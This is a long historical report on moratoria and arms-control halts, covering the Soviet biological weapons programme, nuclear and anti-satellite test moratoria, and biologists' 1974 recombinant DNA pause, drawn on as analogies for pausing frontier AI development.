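The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, well before the United States. Until about 1972 it relied on germs found in nature. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to begin a second phase, in which scientists would use genetic engineering to create germs better suited to war.

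According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the new programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The Ferment project developed weapons against people, and the Ekology project developed weapons against animals and crops.

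Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade researching the history of this work, partly by interviewing about a dozen of the scientists. Their book, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes attempts to combine material from different viruses and to alter germs so that standard tests would miss them. In a project called Hunter, scientists tried to hide a virus inside a bacterium so that killing the bacterium with an antibiotic would release the virus. The Soviet Union never completed a planned system for delivering germs by the SS-18, its largest intercontinental missile.

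Outsiders had one early glimpse of the programme in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had argued for the American renunciation ten years before, found this plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union fell, he went to the city with a team of researchers and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team reported that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and that farm animals had died further along the same line. The spores had escaped from the laboratory. Other governments had been unable to settle the matter for more than a decade because the convention gave them no right to inspect the site.

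Defections revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989. Internal documents show that Soviet leaders discussed how to keep up the cover story as Britain and the United States protested, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. Russian officials went back to denying it after Vladimir Putin became president.

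### What Moscow believed about the American halt

The Soviet Union's actions are consistent with free riding, but also with those of a government that wanted both countries to stop and wrongly thought that the Americans were still working on biological weapons in secret. There is some evidence for the second explanation, and the United States helped to create the misunderstanding.

In the late 1960s American intelligence services fed Moscow false hints of a secret American biological weapons programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identifies one channel as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake by the United States" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. The blog post *Mysteries of the Soviet biological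 weapons program* (2012) offers a simpler explanation for that belief, that Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat because they would have done so themselves.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed in a hidden American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. His account is good evidence of what people inside the Soviet programme thought, but weaker evidence about the men who started it, because, as Zilinskas notes, even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made such decisions.

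According to Zilinskas, Soviet biology was far behind, and scientists who wanted money for genetic engineering won support by stressing its military uses. This explanation does not depend on what Moscow believed about America. If it is right, better proof of the American halt might not have stopped the programme, though it would have deprived its supporters of an argument. The Soviet Union also never filed a formal complaint against the United States under the convention. That is a little odd if it was convinced the Americans were cheating, but a complaint would have drawn attention to its own laboratories.

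The purpose of the weapons is uncertain too. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes a war plan in which plagues would kill the survivors of nuclear strikes on American cities. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that they could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons, or whether it meant to use them against the United States, China or Europe.

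### Attempts to add verification

The Soviet revelations and the discovery of a germ weapons programme in Iraq persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and created an international body to visit some of them and investigate suspected violations.

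In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, the most serious attempt to enforce a convention that its own unilateral halt had helped to bring about. Its negotiators said that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. At a conference that December the Americans proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

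The first American objection had some basis. United Nations inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, and it still took them until 1995 to make Iraq admit that it had made biological weapons. They did this partly by asking what had happened to tonnes of imported nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used. The inspections were slow and incomplete, but they found things that satellites and defectors had missed.

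Secrecy about defensive work weakened the American position. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to understand the threat. Nixon's exemption for defence arguably covered this, but a foreign government would have had trouble distinguishing it from work on a weapon.

Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026) reports that the convention still had no independent inspectors in 2026, although 189 countries had joined. A working group has been preparing proposals for a review conference in 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group's August session made progress on a body to track scientific developments. Some delegates wanted easier access to biological materials and know-how, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse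 transfers. They had five days of negotiation left to finish a report that also has to cover compliance and verification.

The United Nations Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons under a separate arrangement. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked in October 2026 for a review of the arrangement's rules, which date from about 1990. The rules may well be out of date, but a review could also weaken them. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its report does not specify the changes the signatories want. In any case, the arrangement covers the use of weapons, so it would not have exposed a programme like Biopreparat, whose weapons stayed in storage.

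### Answers to the five questions

The United States probably led the Soviet Union in biological weapons in 1969, but Nixon could not be sure of the lead or its size. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons before 1972 was thin. Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons rested on the view that the United States did not need them even if the Soviet Union had them.

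The United States therefore gave up little by halting its program, which made the halt a weak signal in Kydd's sense. It would give up much more by halting frontier AI, because it has no substitute for frontier AI, whereas nuclear weapons could substitute for biological ones. An AI halt would therefore be stronger evidence of American intentions, but it is also harder to imagine a president ordering one.

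Other countries could see much of what the United States did. Nixon publicly announced the halt, the Army destroyed the weapons, and part of Fort Detrick, the main research centre, became a cancer laboratory. But other countries could not confirm that there was no secret programme elsewhere, and American intelligence added to the doubt by hinting that one existed.

The work the United States gave up did reappear in the Soviet Union, on a larger scale and with more dangerous methods. Nobody can say how much of this was leakage, because the Soviet Union might have expanded its programme anyway. The halt did help the Soviet programme, because the United States declassified many documents from its old programme in the 1970s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that a Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American one described in these documents. A country that stops its own work can apparently still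 help others continue theirs if it releases its records.

Whether other countries followed the United States depends on whether one counts signatures or conduct. Supporters of the convention point out that no government today openly claims a right to these weapons, and that those that have made them since 1975 did so in secret. That secrecy is weaker evidence of the convention's effect than it seems, because Soviet leaders were already ashamed of these weapons, or at least careful about what they said, decades earlier. In 1938 a Soviet marshal, Kliment Voroshilov, boasted that his country was ready to use germs if an enemy did so first, and Zilinskas writes that the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion.

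A better argument for the treaty is its effect once the Soviet programme came to light. Britain and the United States could protest that Moscow had broken a promise, and Yeltsin ordered the work to stop in a decree on meeting Russia's obligations under the convention. Nixon's halt had helped to create the convention, which failed to restrain the Soviet Union, its most important target, for about twenty years but then gave a new Russian government a reason to comply. It is unclear whether Russia has complied fully since then, because its military biological laboratories have remained closed to outsiders.

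## Weapons tests: nuclear and anti-satellite moratoria

Governments could check on a rival's nuclear tests far better than on its biological weapons, because a nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris across borders, while a germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Several halts to weapons tests between 1958 and 2022 began without a treaty, and rivals matched some of them within weeks but ignored others for years.

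States test nuclear weapons mainly to find out whether new designs work. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, reports 2,055 tests since 1945. The United States carried out 1,030 of them, so it had the most data to rely on whenever testing stopped. The Soviet Union and Russia carried out 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each.

### 1958 to 1961: a moratorium built on promises

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was ending its nuclear tests but would feel free to resume if others did not stop too. It had just finished a large series, and the United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they were about to begin. According to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then declared himself released from the pledge, and Soviet tests resumed that autumn.

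The Soviet halt lasted six months and no other country joined it, but Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that it put the American government under great political pressure. President Eisenhower already worried about his country's image, and had told his advisers in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He now agreed with Khrushchev that scientists from both blocs should study whether instruments could detect secret tests. Their report was encouraging, and the next day Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations if the Soviet Union did not test either.

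All three powers hurried to finish tests before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union continued testing until 3 November. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that the late Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would hold back for the time being. He could have ended the moratorium in its first week over those tests, but chose to continue it.

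The nuclear test moratorium rested on separate declarations, which grew weaker over time. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said that the United States was free to resume testing and promised only to give notice. The Soviet Union promised not to test unless the Western powers did. TIME had observed a few months earlier that such a promise left the United States an awkward choice between accepting the bad publicity of testing first and continuing a halt that nobody was inspecting.

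France had never joined the moratorium. It wanted its own bomb and refused to give up tests unless the other nuclear powers disarmed. It tested three times in 1960 and once in April 1961. The Soviet Union warned in May 1961 that more French tests might force it to test too. France did not test again that summer, but the Soviet Union resumed testing anyway on 1 September.

The Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin gave a better explanation for this than the French tests, which Moscow had tolerated for 18 months. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he told the Americans that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let it keep the advantage. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his military, and the superpowers were in the middle of a crisis over West Berlin.

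A large test series takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The moratorium did not forbid preparations. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but its atmospheric series began only in April 1962, partly because President Kennedy hesitated and had to ask Britain for the use of Christmas Island. The British were reluctant too. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no strong lobbying for tests from Britain's military or atomic scientists.

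Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two sides in 1961 and 1962. The three powers had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years to 1958. The moratorium apparently postponed many tests without preventing them.

### What instruments could detect

An atmospheric nuclear explosion releases radioactive particles that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. By the 1950s each superpower could usually tell when the other had tested in the air. Rock traps most of the debris from an underground test, so the main evidence is a tremor that may look like an earthquake.

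The scientists who met in 1958 proposed about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships. They expected this network to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Starbird (1959) notes in *Record of Cabinet Meeting by Starbird* that the underground estimate rested largely on a single nuclear test. American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the network would perform worse than expected. Burr and Montford write that this pessimism proved wrong, but it divided the negotiators for years.

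American scientists had also thought of a way to cheat, called decoupling. If a bomb explodes in a large cavity, the hot gas expands and loses pressure before it reaches the walls, so the rock shakes less. In 1966 a small American test in a salt cavity in Mississippi reduced the tremor about seventyfold. But to muffle five kilotons fully, a country would have to dig a cavity roughly 85 metres across without attracting attention. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told the cabinet in 1959 that decoupling could hide much larger shots but was expensive.

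Instruments could not identify every tremor, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit a sample of the sites. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The Soviet Union offered three visits at most, and the United States eventually came down to seven. If a country hid five tests among 100 tremors, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, their chance of detecting at least one would be about 68 percent with 20 visits, 31 percent with seven and 14 percent with three. Intelligence from other sources would have improved these odds by helping inspectors choose which sites to visit.

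Both governments considered more than the odds that inspection would catch cheating. Eisenhower hoped it would open up Soviet society to "qualified observers", which Khrushchev feared. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspection was harder for the weaker side to accept because it would have revealed that weakness as well as any cheating.

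### 1963: Kennedy's suspension and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He said he wanted to show "our good faith and solemn convictions", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. On 2 July Khrushchev called for a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators finished the text in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

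The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests only in places where both sides agreed they could already detect violations with their own equipment. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests made it possible to do without inspectors. Some American officers still doubted that the treaty was safe. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled the military arguing that the Soviets might test behind the moon.

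Writers on graduated reciprocation like this example because events moved so quickly, but the suspension probably had less effect than the timing suggests. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to meet. He also gave up little by making the promise, because the United States had finished its atmospheric series the previous November. Washington had offered a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Moscow had refused each time.

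Khrushchev's situation had changed since then. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had alarmed both governments, and the Soviet Union had fallen out with China, which was building its own bomb. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China. Still, the speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a deal he already had reasons to want. He told Harriman that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt, and he let Soviet newspapers print it.

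The superpowers kept developing nuclear weapons but moved their tests underground, and Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the arms race by making such tests routine. Testing had leaked from one environment to another within the same countries. The move still reduced the harm, because underground tests release much less radiation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that fallout near the American test sites began to approach natural levels. France and China did not sign the treaty and continued atmospheric tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

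The treaty may also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Richard Rhodes, a historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did so by making tests much more expensive. But Kennedy's advisers knew that a determined country could still develop a bomb through underground tests, and China tested its first bomb above ground the year after the treaty.

### 1985 to 1987: the halt that Washington did not match

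Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and asked the United States to do the same. As The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* recounts, he first set the halt to end in December, then extended it to March 1986, and then until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Soviet news agency announced the end of the moratorium the next day, but Gorbachev renewed it after the Chernobyl nuclear accident and later extended it to January 1987.

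The Soviet Union unilaterally halted nuclear testing for almost 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), an internal Soviet document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, recommended resuming after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

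Gorbachev had tried to remove the old obstacle of inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reports that he offered on-site inspection in a letter to President Reagan if the United States also stopped testing. The White House welcomed the offer but rejected the condition. In the summer of 1986, Gorbachev also let American seismologists working for a private environmental group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

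Some of the American doubts about verification were genuine. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how arguments over Soviet cheating held up that treaty in the Senate. But the Reagan administration rejected a moratorium despite the offer of inspections because it wanted to test. It was working on new warheads and on a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, meant to shoot down missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies.

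American officials also questioned Gorbachev's motives. FBIS (1986), the government service that monitored foreign media, thought he had designed his August extension mainly to encourage Reagan's critics in Europe and the United States. It also noted that he was making an unusual effort to justify the halt to the Soviet public. He may well have been trying to influence Western opinion while facing real political difficulty at home.

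Gorbachev won over part of Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for most American tests as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from testing, but the provision never became law. In 1988 each superpower let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The measurements came too late to save the Soviet moratorium, but they weakened the argument that nobody could check a ban.

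### 1992 to 1996: the American halt and a treaty that is not in force

Gorbachev announced a new halt to Soviet nuclear tests in October 1991, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. The United States followed that September, when Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 tests, mostly for safety, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush opposed these limits but signed the bill because it also funded a particle accelerator in Texas. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992. President Clinton extended the halt and conducted none of the 15 permitted tests.

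Britain had to stop as well, because it tested in Nevada. Russia kept to Gorbachev's halt. China tested seven times between October 1993 and July 1996, but Clinton kept the American moratorium in place, much as Eisenhower had after the late Soviet tests in 1958. France resumed testing in September 1995 and carried out six tests, despite protests and boycotts around the world. China and France both stopped after finishing the tests they thought they needed, and then signed a permanent ban.

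The United Nations General Assembly adopted this ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on 10 September 1996. It forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. A network of more than 300 stations and laboratories monitors compliance by measuring tremors, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. The network's design includes 170 seismic stations.

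The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, reports 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 are missing: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Egypt. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Most governments have still behaved as if it were in force, but India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

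### The moratorium under strain

Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. President Putin presented this as matching the United States, which had never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War (formerly Defense) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not the Department of War, and that many of its tests involve no nuclear explosion. Listeners therefore could not tell whether Trump meant explosions, missiles or something else. Within days his energy secretary said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless told the Russian military to begin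 preparing for tests, according to Lendon. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister repeated the promise not to test first.

In January 2026 the current pause in nuclear testing became the longest since 1945. That October, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that the US government had still not made clear whether it would carry out explosive tests.

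The argument is now about very small explosions. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, and both deny it. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring network, told AP that the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere. He has an obvious interest in its reputation, but it did detect North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton. Muffled explosions are harder to detect, a problem already familiar to Eisenhower's cabinet in 1959. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that set off ordinary explosives underground to learn how to recognise them.

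Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists widely believe other nations would follow an American nuclear test with their own and use the opportunity to catch up. China would gain the most per test because it has carried out so few. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), reports that Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to take effect and that the voluntary moratorium is now in question.

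Wider arms control has weakened too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Trump said in October that he was discussing disarmament with both Russia and China, but La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires* (2026) reports no formal negotiations with Beijing, which wants the United States and Russia to cut their larger arsenals first.

### 2022: the anti-satellite pledge

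A missile that hits a satellite leaves thousands of fragments in orbit, any of which can destroy other satellites. China produced more than 3,000 trackable pieces when it destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007. A Russian test in November 2021 produced more than 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, the sea or the air. The pledge was unconditional and had no end date. In December the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to promise the same, by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the promise, most of them members of the European Union.

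The moratorium on anti-satellite tests is weaker than it sounds. Only the United States, Russia, China and India had destroyed a satellite with a missile, and Russia, China and India did not join. Most of the countries that followed the United States could not have carried out such a test anyway. The United States also gave up little. It had already shot down a failing satellite with a missile-defence interceptor in 2008, and it could still practise by aiming at an empty point in space. Russia and China objected that the pledge let the United States keep the weapons. They have long proposed a treaty against weapons in space, which the United States considers impossible to verify.

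As in 1963, the moratorium covered the kind of test that outsiders could detect. Radar can track debris the size of a grapefruit, so nobody can destroy a satellite secretly. A missile test designed to miss its target is much harder to distinguish from an ordinary launch.

A rival responded better to an earlier anti-satellite halt. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to launch anti-satellite weapons as long as others refrained. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in a test two years later, but Congress then banned further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union held back. As in 1992, Congress imposed the restraint against the president's wishes.

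### Why some halts were matched

Two explanations compete. Rivals may match a halt when they can check it, or when they no longer want to do what it forbids.

| Halt | Did rivals still want to test? | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, March 1958 | Yes, the United States and Britain were about to begin a series | In the air, but not small tests underground | None |
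| All three powers, autumn 1958 | Less, since all had just finished a series | As in March | Joint halt for almost three years |
| United States, June 1963 | Not much in the air | Yes, in the air | Treaty within two months |
| Soviet Union, August 1985 | Yes | Mostly, and Moscow offered inspections | None from Washington |
| United States, September 1992 | France and China did for a few years | Yes, except very small tests | All five powers stopped by July 1996 |
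| United States, April 2022 | Russia, China and India kept the option | Yes | 36 other states, none with a record of such tests |

The second explanation fits better. Instruments did not improve between March and October 1958, but by October all three powers had completed a series of tests. In 1985 Washington refused Gorbachev's offer of inspections, yet in 1992 it stopped testing without a new inspection agreement. This comparison is weaker because the Cold War had ended in between. The reasoning could also be circular if the only evidence that a government no longer wanted to test is that it stopped. But the planned series of 1958 and the French and Chinese programmes of the 1990s are independent evidence, because others could see that those governments had tests left to do.

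Detectability influenced which tests governments agreed to stop. They could ban atmospheric tests in 1963 without inspectors, but had to leave underground tests, which were harder to detect, for later. Anthropic says a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, which would make frontier AI more like the underground tests of 1958.

The United States was ahead throughout, and it gave up less by halting its tests than the Soviet Union did. When everyone stops testing, the country with the most data keeps its advantage, so a joint halt appealed to Washington once it had the designs it wanted, while weaker powers had a reason to finish their tests first. Gorbachev's 1985 halt probably required the greatest sacrifice of those in the table, yet it drew the least response from the government he was trying to persuade. This fits poorly with the theory that signals work best when they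 require sacrifice, although the halt may have contributed to the trust that Western leaders placed in him a few years later. A country that leads in AI and proposes a joint pause should expect countries behind it to ask for time to catch up.

When one country gave up weapons tests, others had little reason to replace them. Cancelling an American test does not create extra demand for a Chinese one, whereas when an AI company stops, its competitors can take its customers. Most of the leakage in these cases came from the superpowers moving their tests underground or making up for the moratorium with later tests in 1961 and 1962.

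The testing halts of the 1990s have lasted more than 30 years in the United States and Russia, even though the treaty meant to make them permanent is not in force. Each government has mostly promised not to be the first to resume. Such a promise is easy to make and for others to judge, but it offers no protection once somebody breaks it. In 1961 the United States resumed testing within two weeks of the Soviet Union. Floyd warned in April 2026 that a new test by any country could start a spiral that nobody could stop.

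## Biology research: recombinant DNA, influenza and human cloning

Governments decided to halt germ weapons and weapons tests, but biologists have twice paused some of their own experiments before any government ordered them to, in 1974 and in 2012. The first pause ended in February 1975, a month before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) treats the two events as a pair because individual scientists organised one and states the other. Governments later tried and failed to write a treaty against human cloning, although nearly all of them opposed the practice.

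### The scientists' pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They typically insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into the bacterium *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the plan. By 1973 other researchers had found much easier ways to join DNA.

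In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Researchers could still work with other animal DNA if they thought carefully about it first. The eleven signatories wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging a potential risk with hardly any data, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

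Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had led the development of the method, which made researchers who were behind them suspicious of the pause. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague's complaint that the Americans were creating a "closed shop" by getting the first interesting results and then keeping everyone else from using the technique. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, found the same worry among other European biologists, who already thought they lagged behind the United States.

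Scientists still paused the recombinant DNA experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a study for an American bioethics commission, Robert Cook-Deegan also says he knows of no violations.

However, nobody inspected laboratories, and a later episode suggests how long a breach could stay hidden. In early 1977, when NIH guidelines had replaced the pause, two researchers in San Francisco cloned rat genes in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, had cloned the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. He destroyed the bacteria in March, after his laboratory chief had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. The public learned of it at the end of September, from a reporter's story in the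 journal *Science*. A breach in 1974 could have stayed hidden for as long or longer, though none has come to light in the half century since.

### Asilomar and the rules that replaced the pause

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter. About 150 people attended, including 35 scientists from Europe. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers took precautions in proportion to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as filtered air and sealed cabinets, and biological ones, in the form of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. NIH's new advisory committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted its conclusions as interim rules.

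Fear of regulation was a second motive for the organisers. *Trust in Science*, an article on bans in gene editing, quotes Berg's later remark that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They had reason to keep their promise, because a scandal might have led Congress to intervene. They also had reason to keep the discussion narrow, and the conference left out the use of the technique in weapons and the ethics of altering people.

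NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 for ordinary laboratories to P4, where workers change their clothes and shower on the way in and out. Britain wrote its own rules. A government committee under Eric Ashby, set up in July 1974, concluded that precautions could control the risk, and a second committee under Robert Williams published a code of practice in the summer of 1976. The British code required stricter laboratory conditions than the NIH guidelines but covered weakened bacteria in less detail. A national board that included laboratory workers and members of the public judged experiments case by case.

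The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, first advised the rest of Western Europe to follow the American guidelines, then let each country choose between the two sets. It also told NIH that the evidence did not justify stricter guidelines. Cassata and de Chadarevian cite the science journalist Nicholas Wade, who thought this gave EMBO a kind of "veto power" over the American draft.

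### Why the pause held across borders

Few people could do the experiments. About fifty molecular biologists from twelve countries attended EMBO's 1972 workshop on the enzymes that cut DNA. These people met several times a year, and the Americans used the meetings to prepare their colleagues for the proposals. Daniel Nathans, one of the signatories, described the proposals to a workshop in Belgium two months before they appeared, and his audience broadly agreed with them. Another signatory, David Baltimore, described them at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterwards.

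They also depended on the same journals and a small number of public funders. Anyone who broke the pause would have found the result awkward to publish, and his next grant application would have gone to the people whose request he had ignored. Funders could enforce rules even on work done abroad. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. American rules still applied to him because federal money had paid for the molecules and his university had promised to protect human subjects wherever its researchers worked. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

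The pause was also short. Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists to hold off on two types of experiment until a meeting, not to give up recombinant DNA. A lab that cheated could therefore have gained a lead of a few months at most, in a field that had nothing to sell yet. In terms of the repeated game described earlier, each player gave up little by holding back in a given round, and all of them expected to meet again.

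The leaders' pause drew new competitors into the field, and they used the time to prepare. A new European laboratory under construction in Heidelberg had planned to emphasise the structure of molecules. After Asilomar, the European delegates urged it to take up recombinant DNA as "a matter of urgency" if Europe wanted to keep up with the United States. The laboratory put up a containment building for about two million dollars and hired four research groups in the field. The Soviet Union had also prepared for nuclear tests during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, but the Europeans prepared openly and broke no promise.

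### Work that moved to escape the rules

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, soon tried a stricter halt. In July 1976 its council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium another three months. A panel of residents studied the question over the winter, and in early 1977 the council let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

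Tom Maniatis had just joined Harvard as an assistant professor. According to Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis*, he never moved into his laboratory there and went instead to Cold Spring Harbor, where the director, James Watson, offered him a bench. Baltimore, who had signed the call for a worldwide pause, predicted that the local ban would cause an exodus. At the time, though, the ban had directly affected only one Harvard researcher, Maniatis. Leakage in his case was close to 100 percent, since he could continue his work in a neighbouring state.

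In 1978 another Harvard biologist, Walter Gilbert, flew to England with a group of students and boxed laboratory equipment to try to make bacteria produce human insulin. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that only Britain allowed the experiment, because its regulations were less stringent. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, Gilbert instead says that he needed a P4 laboratory, and that Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, had one. His version is more convincing, because Porton Down required strict precautions, including gas masks and compulsory showers, which people trying to escape safety rules would usually avoid. The team worked there for a month and failed, which the Crimson blamed on contaminated equipment.

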